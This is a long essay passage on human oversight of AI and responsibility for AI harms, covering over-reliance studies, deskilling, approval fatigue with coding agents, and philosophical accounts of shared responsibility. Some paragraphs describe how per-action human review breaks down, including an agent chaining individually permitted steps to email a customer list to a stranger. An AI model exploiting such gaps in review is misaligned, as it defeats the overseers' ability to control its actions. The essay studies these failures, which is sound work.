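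Having an AI system explain itself only sometimes reduces over-reliance. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but that they can also increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations may therefore help least when output is hard to verify, which is when overseers most need help. Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

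People do not always defer to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public, who identified something themselves before seeing an AI's advice. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Deciding first may have made them more stubborn. Such resistance protects against a bad system, but an overseer who overrules correct outputs loses the benefit of a good one and can cause harm. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically repeat whatever a machine tells them, though it does not show that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors.

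### Loss of skill

Overseers can lose knowledge they had at the start. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they had started using it in other colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so part of the fall may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients.

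However, doctors in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 percent when they didn't. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall while its doctors became less able to notice those the AI missed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that experts will become less able to catch AI's mistakes wherever it takes over the practice that keeps them competent. The piece recommends that experts regularly work without the system, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot from time to time. That seems sensible, though employers who bought the system to save labour may be reluctant to pay for it.

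### Self-control and fitting intentions

It is difficult to tell from outside whether an overseer was unable or unwilling to pay attention, but the effort required clearly matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

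In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how overseers experience their work. They gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 test answers, a little under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They found it more pleasant to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the AI's worst mistakes are presumably not in the easy tests. The study was small, and it provides more evidence about participants' motivation than about their accuracy.

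The working developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the finished product. They tended to delegate small, simple tasks, for which this level of oversight may be reasonable.

Employers can also unintentionally weaken an overseer's intention to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrules the system may let a doubtful output stand because she fears she can't justify her decision. An overseer who must fill vacancies with the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings has two goals that can conflict. Researchers have tested overseers' intentions much less than the other conditions, probably because a bad motive is harder to create in an experiment than a software error.

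### Approving each action

A company might try to guarantee control over an agent by requiring a person to approve everything it does. Some coding tools work this way by default, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Others let the agent act freely inside a "sandbox", a closed-off part of the computer, and require approval only for actions outside it. Still others ask the user to approve a plan once, before work begins.

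Requiring a person to approve every action becomes impractical because the reviews take too long. Suppose an agent asks for permission 300 times in a session. At 15 seconds per request, roughly the time the graders had for each answer, the reviewer would spend 75 minutes on approvals. If one request in ten deserves five minutes of thought, those 30 requests take 150 minutes and the other 270 take about 68, for a total of more than three and a half hours. A person supervising three such agents would need nearly eleven hours to review one session of each.

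The figure of 300 is only an illustration, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "hundreds of prompts per session" as the reason some users turn off approval requests altogether. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not include enough information for the user to judge it (a few reports had both faults). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

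*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust. A log that shows 300 approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone oversaw the agent.

More patience from reviewers would not entirely solve the problem, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Opening a list of customers is not unusual for an agent, and neither is sending an email. If it emails the list to a stranger, the harm comes from the combination, and a reviewer who sees one request at a time may approve both.

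*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction". That is a little strong, since a patient person could do it for a slow agent with few steps, but the agent would then save her little work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that users instead oversee the terms on which they delegate. The interface would group an agent's actions by goal, show how the agent had understood the task, and let the user correct that understanding as it works. The user would control what the agent is trying to do and where it may act, but would no longer see every step, and a mistake within those terms could still get through.

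### Overseers with AI assistance

If people are poor at monitoring machines, another machine might help them. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. The drone had ten emergencies, caused by problems such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose a response to each. The screen always showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or blocked unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. It never blocked the right action. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before they answered questions about responsibility.

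The assistance improved safety only when it left people one available action, and so nothing to decide. These people made better and faster decisions than everyone else, but felt less responsible for the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but having two or four options instead of six did not measurably improve their decisions.

Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer under such conditions. They also warn designers against adding a pseudo-choice to make the overseer feel responsible again. For example, participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

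The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and it used a simulation in which nobody stood to lose anything. It still bears on the dispute about sharing responsibility, because all four groups rated the developer about equally responsible. People with a single option felt less responsible themselves, but they did not hold the developer more responsible, even though it had made the decision for them.

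### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a human who had little control over it may take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, used the crashes of two Boeing aircraft to explain the idea on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. People at first blamed the pilots, who were the humans nearest to the failure and the easiest to identify. Later it became clear that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down, and in Laux's view the pilots had no chance.

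The four conditions help distinguish a moral crumple zone from ordinary fault. If an overseer lacked causal power or epistemic access through no fault of her own, blaming her is a mistake, even if her contract clearly put her in charge. Gaube and colleagues call such arrangements an illusion of control, because the overseer is held responsible for harm she cannot prevent. The Tempe operator's case is mixed, because her inattention was partly her own fault and partly the company's.

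An ineffective overseer can also protect a system from rejection before anything goes wrong. Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human cannot correct the system, this trust is misplaced, and people may accept a system they would otherwise have refused. A company might then benefit from a powerless overseer both when it sells the system and when the system fails.

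### What follows if control is weak

One response to these findings is to stop using control as the standard for oversight. In most of these studies, someone other than the overseer had decided the things that affected whether she caught an error, such as how many cases she had to check, what the screen showed her and how much practice she got. Gaube and colleagues similarly extend oversight beyond the person at the screen to developers who can retrain the system and compliance officers who can order them to. On this reading, the experiments show that good oversight depends on what all these people do, and that safety should not rest on a single human.

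A defender of control can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. If people should be able to correct a system but cannot, nobody should use it until they can. Lowering the standard because so many systems fail to meet it would be like abolishing the driving test because too many people fail. Green's demand for evidence in advance fits this view, as does a remark by Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture, who appeared on the podcast with Laux. He said that if a technology is not ready for a medical use, "maybe it's not the right technology in this moment in time".

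These experiments don't settle which conclusion is right, because they measure how well people perform, not what standard they should have to meet. Anyone who gives up control still needs a reason to think developers and compliance officers will do better than operators, and the experiments tested neither group. Developers and compliance officers are also people checking machines, although they usually have more time. Refusing every system that its users cannot reliably correct would also harm people. It might have kept AI out of the Danish clinics, where doctors found more adenomas with it than without it. The case for refusal is strongest where a missed error would be serious and permanent, and where people could manage tolerably well without the system.

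## Oversight as shared moral responsibility: what it means and why it is defended

Hospitals will keep using some AI systems that their doctors cannot reliably correct. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than human radiologists classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer.

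The radiologist could have recommended the biopsy anyway, but he had a good reason to defer. Believers in shared responsibility therefore look beyond him to the hospital, the programmers and the company that employed them. Lang and colleagues want all of these to take on some responsibility voluntarily, even if none of them is to blame. But defenders of shared responsibility disagree about what the parties share, how they hold it and who the parties are.

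### What the parties share

The parties might share a duty to prevent harm. The hospital could track how often the system misses a cancer, and the developer could test it on unusual tumours. Or they might share an obligation to explain their decisions afterwards, so that the patient's family could ask the radiologist why he deferred, the hospital why it trusted the system, and the developer how it had tested it. They might share blame, but only if each of them did something wrong. Paying compensation is separate from these, because an insurer can pay the family without having had any part in the death.

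Defenders of shared responsibility do not usually want to blame innocent people. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm their systems cause, even when they are not blameworthy, because those systems have a special connection to the professionals' own agency. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites a stranger may have done nothing wrong, but she should do more for the stranger than a passer-by would.

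Lang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through "forced supererogation", a term they borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act is a good act that goes beyond duty. It is "forced" when the only alternative is wrong but not blameworthy. The idea is awkward because an act that a person cannot refuse without doing wrong looks much like a duty. Goetze's version is simpler because it calls taking responsibility a requirement.

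### How they hold it

Two lifeguards at the same pool each have a full duty to watch the swimmers. If a child drowns and a court orders the pool's owner and the lifeguards' employer to compensate the family, it may split the bill between them. People can easily divide a cost into portions, but a duty to watch or to explain is much harder to divide. (Whether each lifeguard will in practice watch less carefully because the other is there is a separate question, and a serious one.)

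People can also hold responsibility jointly. Miller (2025) argues that when politicians and commanders knowingly deploy an unpredictable autonomous weapon, they share responsibility for the resulting unjust deaths with any designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information. On this account, only the people who acted together are responsible, not the group they form. Others believe that a group can be responsible in its own right. The disagreement matters for AI because companies make most of the decisions about building and selling it.

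### Can a company be responsible?

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can be a moral agent. His main evidence was its internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. When managers follow this structure, in his view, their separate choices become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons.

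Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact account in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the relevant considerations, and has the control needed to choose between its options. They also argue that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think.

Suppose a company will release an AI model only if its tests were adequate and its monitoring is ready. Three managers vote on each condition separately. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben accepts the tests but not the monitoring, and Chloe accepts the monitoring but not the tests. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although two of its three managers think it should not.

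Manuel Velasquez objected in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. He argued that a company acts only through the bodies of its members, so only its members act and can be responsible. In the example, all three managers accepted the voting rule, and Ben and Chloe could have refused to go along with its result. Blaming the company might let the managers escape blame, and any fine would fall partly on shareholders who knew nothing about the release.

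But people can hold the company responsible without excusing its managers. If the model harms someone, Ben can explain his own vote, but the release was largely due to the voting rule, which he may be unable to change on his own. The objection is strongest against blaming a company, because a company cannot feel guilt. It is weaker against the claim that a company can have duties, explain its actions and pay. After the Tempe crash, Uber created a safety department, which an individual engineer could not have done.

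### Who shares it

Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, finds none of the usual candidates (developers, users, owners, regulators, legislators or even the technical system) convincing as the sole bearer of responsibility. He also considers the whole "ecosystem" of people, organisations and machines, but it lacks the awareness and rationality that a responsible party needs, and nobody can reward or punish it as a whole. Stahl concludes that an ecosystem is responsible only if it establishes who is answerable, so a group of companies could fall short even if each had an excellent ethics policy.

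The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers disagree about whether only humans can bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers of technology, such as Peter-Paul Verbeek, see moral agency as shared between people and the things they use. Most others do not extend it to AI systems. Miller argues that such systems care about nothing and cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Goetze compares blaming an AI system to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

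In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of what AI systems really are. They imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. Maritime law has long dealt with distant or unknown owners by letting people sue the ship, which a court can seize and sell. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts could similarly seize an ownerless AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

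This might help victims when no owner can be found, but it concerns sanctions rather than moral responsibility. It would also need careful limits, so that a company with living, solvent managers could not direct its victims to a program that has no money.

### Harm from innocent acts

Harmless steps can combine to cause harm, as with the agent that emailed a customer list to a stranger. Many people and programs acting without a plan can cause harm in the same way. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the result a "distributed moral action", which is morally good or bad even though the local interactions that produced it were neither.

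Financial markets provide a possible example. *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age* (de Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues, 2025) says that algorithmic trading can cause a "flash crash" that destroys billions of dollars, and that it may be impossible to know exactly who or what caused it. If every trading program involved had followed a sensible rule about selling when prices fall, an investigator who examined each rule for a fault would find none.

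In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Floridi instead works backwards from the outcome, assigning full moral responsibility by default to every agent in the network that was causally relevant to it, whatever the agent intended. Reasons can override this default. He adapts the idea partly from strict liability in law and partly from back propagation, which trains a neural network by tracing an error back through its layers and adjusting the connections that contributed to it. The comparison with back propagation suggests that the purpose is to correct rather than punish. If all the traders know that they will all have to answer for a crash, each has a reason to watch what the whole market is doing.

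Floridi's rule is less harsh than some older forms of collective responsibility. In an earlier paper on distributed morality, Floridi describes the practice of holding a whole group responsible for what some members did, even if the rest were not involved. His own rule applies only to agents that contributed causally.

An obvious objection is that causal relevance includes far too many people. Herzberg's decision to cross the road was causally relevant to her own death, so a strict reading of the default would make her fully responsible for it. Floridi can answer that the overriding clause is meant for such cases, but whether this works depends on which excuses count. If "I could not have known" is enough, almost everyone in a network of innocent acts will be excused, and the original problem returns. Otherwise, people will be fully responsible for something they had no way to prevent.

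The second option is tolerable only if "responsibility" means something milder than blame, such as having to help repair the network. The argument is then plausible, but it gives reasons to review and improve a system rather than to blame the people in it.

### Taking part in a harmful structure

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young began with the example of sweatshops. Shoppers who buy cheap clothes do not mistreat the workers who sew them, and usually break no rule, but they help sustain an industry in which others mistreat those workers. Young thought the shoppers were not guilty, but that the matter still concerned them.

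In a 2006 essay and the posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, Iris Marion Young set out a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results shares responsibility for making it less unjust. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not single out a few culprits. People can discharge it only by acting together, since one person, such as a single shopper, can change very little. Young suggested that people judge how much to do by their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the greatest interest in change.

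Young's model fits some uses of AI better than a search for wrongdoers would. De Vaujany and colleagues describe police forces that use past crime records to train software that predicts where crime will happen. The force sends more patrols to those places and finds more crime there. The new records then seem to confirm the prediction, although they partly reflect where the police were looking. The analyst, the software company and the officer on patrol may all be doing their jobs properly. Under Young's model, they should still act together to break this loop, and the company and the police chief should do the most because they have the most power over it.

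In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that nothing follows from neglecting the duties Young describes. Suppose the software company has a duty to correct the loop this year and does nothing. If the company is at fault next year for that past failure, then responsibility is backward-looking after all. If it is not at fault, it can neglect its duty every year and never have anything to regret.

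Young allowed people to criticise those who do too little, but she did not want to call this blame, because she feared that blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. That may well be true of shoppers, whose individual part is tiny and whose duty is vague. It is much less convincing for a company that has a contract and a budget and has received a complaint. Nussbaum's correction seems right for such a company, and it leaves most of the model intact, because a duty can be forward-looking when someone acquires it and still give rise to blame when she neglects it.

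### Answering without fault

A lorry driver takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. Bernard Williams used this case to illustrate "agent-regret", the particular sorrow people feel when their own action led to a terrible result. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes the child's family.

Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). The driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and everyone who drives has an obligation to try to avoid accidents. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault. The two conditions are together sufficient for answerability, but Kiener does not claim that they are necessary.

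A driver who has caused a death should explain to the family what he did, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in the death. A few sentences may be enough. The family is entitled to hear this from him even if they already know all the facts. An eyewitness cannot answer on his behalf, because only the driver can give his own reasons. A driver who is strictly answerable in this way can avoid blame by showing that he took care, whereas evidence of care makes no difference under strict liability in law.

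Kiener's argument for this builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it. If a parent has a reason to take her children to the beach today but cannot, she has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow, making it up to them in some other way, or at least apologising.

This is harder to apply to the driver, because he met all his obligations. Kiener replies that the outcome still did not match the aim of the driver's precautions, which was a safe journey. The next best thing the driver can do is avoid treating the family with disrespect, as he would if he shrugged and called the death mere bad luck. Answering their questions is a central part of avoiding that disrespect.

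This is the weakest step in the argument. If the driver's only reason was to take care, he acted on it fully and left no reason unmet. Kiener's argument requires that the driver had a reason not to hit the child, as well as a reason to try not to. Many people would accept that he had one, but someone who believes that morality can only require people to try would not. Kiener calls the argument an inference to the best explanation rather than a conclusive proof.

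### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He thinks people are answerable for what reflects their judgement. A harmful act reflects the agent's judgement if she still endorses her reason for it afterwards, or if it would make sense for her to change how she makes such decisions. The driver did not hit the child for a reason he could now endorse. He also has nothing to change, since he drove as well as anyone could.

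Kiener replies that Shoemaker's view leaves out a wrong the driver could do after the accident, by refusing to speak to the parents. Strict answerability explains why this would wrong them. A follower of Shoemaker might say that the driver owes them only ordinary kindness. But a stranger who saw the accident would owe them much the same kindness, and the parents have a claim on the driver that they do not have on the stranger. Kiener therefore has the stronger argument, at least about the parents' claim.

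It is less clear that the claim describes moral responsibility. Shoemaker's followers can accept that the driver owes an explanation but deny that this makes him responsible for the death. They can add that even if strict answerability is a kind of responsibility, there may still be no one responsible in the sense associated with blame when an AI system causes harm. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) addresses a related charge, that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms.

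Kiener's second reply does not depend on the name. A responsibility gap exists only when nobody is responsible and somebody ought to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap, because nobody needs to be. Kiener argues that if everyone involved in an AI accident had to answer to the victims, there would be no further need for blame unless their answers revealed a fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to say what else would be missing.

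They might say that victims sometimes want to resent someone, and that a polite explanation from 20 blameless people is no substitute. That is probably true of many victims, but their wanting someone to resent does not make anyone deserve resentment.

### An abundance of responsible people

When an AI system drives the lorry, many people may meet both clauses. Kiener works out who does by imagining Carol, who writes the software for a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns or operates the car.

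In one version, an unexpected fault in Carol's system and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings each make the car speed up, and either alone would have caused the crash. Both Carol and Dan caused it, and both are fully answerable. In another version, Carol's backup system would have failed if Dan's settings had not made the car speed up first. Only Dan is answerable in this version, because Carol's system did not cause the crash.

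In the most realistic version, Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors report clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that responsibility should be proportionate to a person's causal contribution. But how much Carol and Dan contributed depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributed less than in the first version, where either of them alone was enough. If it means making a difference to whether the thing happens, each contributed more, because the crash required both of them. Kiener thinks the size of a contribution can affect how strong someone's obligation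 to answer is, and perhaps whom the victims should ask first, but not whether someone has to answer, because a person is either answerable or not.

The obligation clause is also easy to meet. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the harms normally associated with it. They also have further obligations that depend on their role, and several of the roles he describes had a rough counterpart in Tempe.

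| Role | Obligation, according to Kiener | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Build in safeguards for unexpected conditions | The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Interface designers | Make the system's status and risks clear to the user | The alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Users | Stay alert and take over when necessary | The operator was looking down |
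| Executives | Give safety enough weight against commercial goals | Uber cut the crew to one person so that it could run more cars |
| Regulatory officers | Keep safety rules up to date with the technology | Arizona did not review safety plans before testing began |

Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap, but he does not think this solves the problem. With abundance, he writes, "we cannot use what we have", because there may be too many people to hold them all answerable, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

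One solution is for a party to volunteer to be held responsible. A company that declares itself responsible gives victims permission to hold it answerable, so they do not treat it unjustly by singling it out. Critics of earlier theories of "taking responsibility" had objected that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. Kiener can reply that the responsibility already existed. His later book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), draws on international law, where a state that waives its immunity similarly opens itself to a claim. The weakness of the proposal is that parties have less reason to volunteer the more they stand to lose.

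The causal requirement is a bigger problem for oversight than Kiener allows. He sets aside the problems omissions raise, but many failures of oversight are omissions, such as the failure of Uber's supervisors to watch the cabin videos. At least some of these supervisors would meet the requirement under Porter and colleagues' test for causes, which also covers omissions. Kiener acknowledges that if the requirement is dropped altogether, even more people may count as responsible.

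Carol's unused backup is also an uncomfortable case. Her safety system was broken, but she would owe the victims nothing because Dan's settings failed first. A believer in control gaps would say that, if she could have known about the fault, she had exposed people to an unacceptable risk. Strict answerability therefore cannot be the whole of shared responsibility, because somebody also has to check the backups that have not yet failed.

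### Replacing the culprit with a story

Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and a second chief executive left. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East uses this history to argue that removing one person rarely deals with the causes of a failure. It recommends a joint reconstruction, which it calls "narrative responsibility".

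De Vaujany and colleagues argue that the traditional search for a responsible individual relies on three assumptions: that causes lead directly to effects, that an action and its consequences happen close together in space and time, and that conscious human intention is what matters. A social media post can violate all three. Someone writes it for a few friends, and years later an algorithm spreads it in a different context, making her look like a person she never was or no longer is.

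On this view, which follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, people give and accept responsibility by telling a story about events. A third party can attribute an action to someone, as a court does. A technology can also make people responsible by giving them a role. Turnitin, which universities use against plagiarism, only finds matching strings of text, but once a university adopts it, a student with many matches becomes a suspected cheat and the teacher becomes a detective. Finally, people can take responsibility by retelling the story with themselves as the ones who must act.

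The second of these is the most useful for thinking about oversight. When Uber put one operator in a car and told her to watch the road, it also decided whom people would look to first after a crash. A designer who recognised this could ask, before the system went into use, whether the person in that role would be able to do the job.

The management article applies the theory by advising managers to ask about incentives and ignored warnings, as well as technical faults, after an accident. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, the company publicly explained which adjustments had gone wrong. The article suggests that a fuller account might also have covered competitive pressure to release the product quickly. It also recommends review panels where employees of any rank can speak openly, and regular reflection when nothing has gone wrong. Its model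 is aviation, where airlines such as Air France and KLM convene panels to draw lessons rather than assign blame.

There is a good practical reason for this, since people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and a company cannot correct mistakes it does not know about. The article says that the airlines' approach has "demonstrably" improved safety, but it gives no figures. Airlines also work under regulators who can compel changes, so the evidence from aviation supports joint reconstruction alongside outside enforcement and does not show that joint reconstruction would work alone. The article itself proposes the practice as a complement to legal standards. De Vaujany and colleagues also accept ordinary attribution of responsibility in some cases, such as when someone uses social media to incite violence.

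The main danger, as De Vaujany and colleagues admit, is that leaders will control the story. Shared authorship is some protection, but employees still depend on the company for their jobs, and several people can agree on a comfortable account. De Vaujany and colleagues do not believe that reality is "just stories", so such an account can be factually wrong. Somebody outside the company needs access to the logs and the power to contradict the company's account.

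Victims may also be left out. Kiener's driver must answer to the child's family, whether or not he learns anything from doing so. Most of the management article's examples are reviews among employees, and a company could learn a great deal from such a review without telling the bereaved what it found.

De Vaujany and colleagues argue that an earlier narrative theory by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh risks diluting responsibility and leaves unclear how to distribute it in practice. They advise professionals to consider values when designing systems and to make the systems' assumptions easier to see. This advice is sensible, but it does not specify what a hospital, a developer and a radiologist must each do.

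## The objection that sharing responsibility dilutes accountability

The main objection to shared responsibility is that it makes it normal for each party to pass responsibility to another. Suppose a patient dies of a cancer that a radiologist missed while relying on an AI system, and the family asks who is accountable. The radiologist says he followed a system with a better record than his own. The hospital says it bought the system from a reputable company, and the company says it always meant a doctor to make the final decision. These statements may all be true, but the family still does not know who is accountable for the missed cancer.

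### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the four barriers to accountability that she described: many people contribute to a system, people attribute harm to "bugs" as if nobody could have prevented it, people shift blame to a convenient target, and companies claim the benefits of owning a system while disclaiming responsibility for the harm it does.

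Only one of these barriers, the problem of many hands, depends on the number of parties involved. A programmer who works alone can still blame a bug, and a company that does everything itself can still disclaim liability in its licence. Some of the problems that critics attribute to sharing responsibility would therefore remain even if one party held all of it.

Critics who say that sharing "dilutes" responsibility may be making any of three claims. The moral claim is that each additional party reduces the responsibility that the others bear. The psychological claim is that people who share responsibility feel it less and take less care. The institutional claim is that when many parties are responsible, nobody can hold any one of them accountable. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, ten sailors who sink a ship together might feel no responsibility, even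 though each is fully to blame and a court can identify and try them all.

### The moral claim: responsibility as a pie

The moral claim assumes that each person becomes less responsible when others share the responsibility. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected this assumption in a passage that Kiener quotes: responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Someone can be fully responsible for a harm without being solely responsible for it. Zimmerman argues that the mere presence of other wrongdoers excuses nobody. If two men rob a shop together, neither is less to blame because the other took part.

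Kiener tests the idea on Carol, the software engineer, and Dan, who runs the self-driving car. In one version, her software fault and his settings would each have caused the crash alone, so philosophers call the crash "overdetermined". If Dan had chosen different settings, the fault in Carol's software would still have caused the crash, and she alone would have had to answer for it. If responsibility were divided like a pie, Dan's actual settings would halve what she owes the victims, although her code, testing and knowledge are the same in both cases. On Zimmerman's view, she is fully responsible either way, and Dan's settings mean only that he is fully responsible too.

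Kiener supports this with a principle that the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls "Individualism". According to this principle, how responsible a person is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome, and the relation between them, not on how many other people caused it.

The principle doesn't quite settle the matter, because other people can change the relation. If causing a crash means making a difference to whether it happens, Dan's settings change Carol's relation to the crash. It would have depended on her fault without them, but with them it would have happened anyway, so she no longer seems responsible. But the same reasoning excuses Dan. It would also excuse two assassins who shoot a man at the same instant, since either bullet alone would have killed him. This is a good reason to doubt that responsibility is only a matter of making a difference, rather than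 to think that a second assassin dilutes the guilt of the first.

### Where degrees remain

In the foggy version, the crash needed both Carol's software and Dan's tyres. Philosophers call this joint causation, and Kiener thinks it is the usual pattern when AI causes harm.

Kiener finds a mistake in the argument for Sara Bernstein's proportionality principle. The principle says that a person's responsibility matches her causal contribution, which might seem to divide responsibility into shares. Bernstein starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they cause, and infers that they are responsible only for the part they cause. This confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole outcome. If one company leaks a customer's address and another leaks her card number, each has caused a separate part of the damage, so it makes sense to divide the damage between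 them. But Carol and Dan each contributed to a single death, which has no separate parts, so neither is responsible for half of it.

Kiener nevertheless keeps the principle and gives it a better justification. Carol fully caused the overdetermined crash but only contributed to the one in the fog. Her relation to the outcome differs between the two cases, so by Kaiserman's principle the amount of blame she deserves may differ too, although she has to answer for the crash in both.

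The moral claim that sharing responsibility dilutes blame is false as a general rule, but something close to it is often true in large organisations. Someone who contributed very little may deserve very little blame, and in a project with a thousand staff almost everyone contributes very little. Each person's blame is small because of what that person did, regardless of the headcount. Large projects do tend to divide work into small pieces, though, so a large staff and little individual blame usually occur together, and the victims may not care much which one is the cause.

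### The psychological claim: taking less care

People can bear full responsibility and still behave as if somebody else had it. John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the classic experiment on this in 1968. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one of them, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 percent when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31 percent when they believed four others were. Psychologists call this effect "diffusion of responsibility".

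The victim's chance of getting help may fall much less than each bystander's chance of helping. The other listeners were recordings too, but suppose they had been real people who each behaved like the students and decided independently. The chance that at least one would help is then about 86 percent with two listeners and 84 percent with five, almost the same as with one. On these assumptions, adding people would have almost no effect on safety. Real overseers probably do worse, because they often rely on the same screen or report and so make the same mistakes.

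People can also pay less attention when they share a task with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that they believed a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects. People who worked alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people who worked with the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost the whole of each board and said they had worked hard, so those who worked with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they looked at. The study was a small laboratory experiment, and it can be reasonable to rely somewhat on a partner that is usually right.

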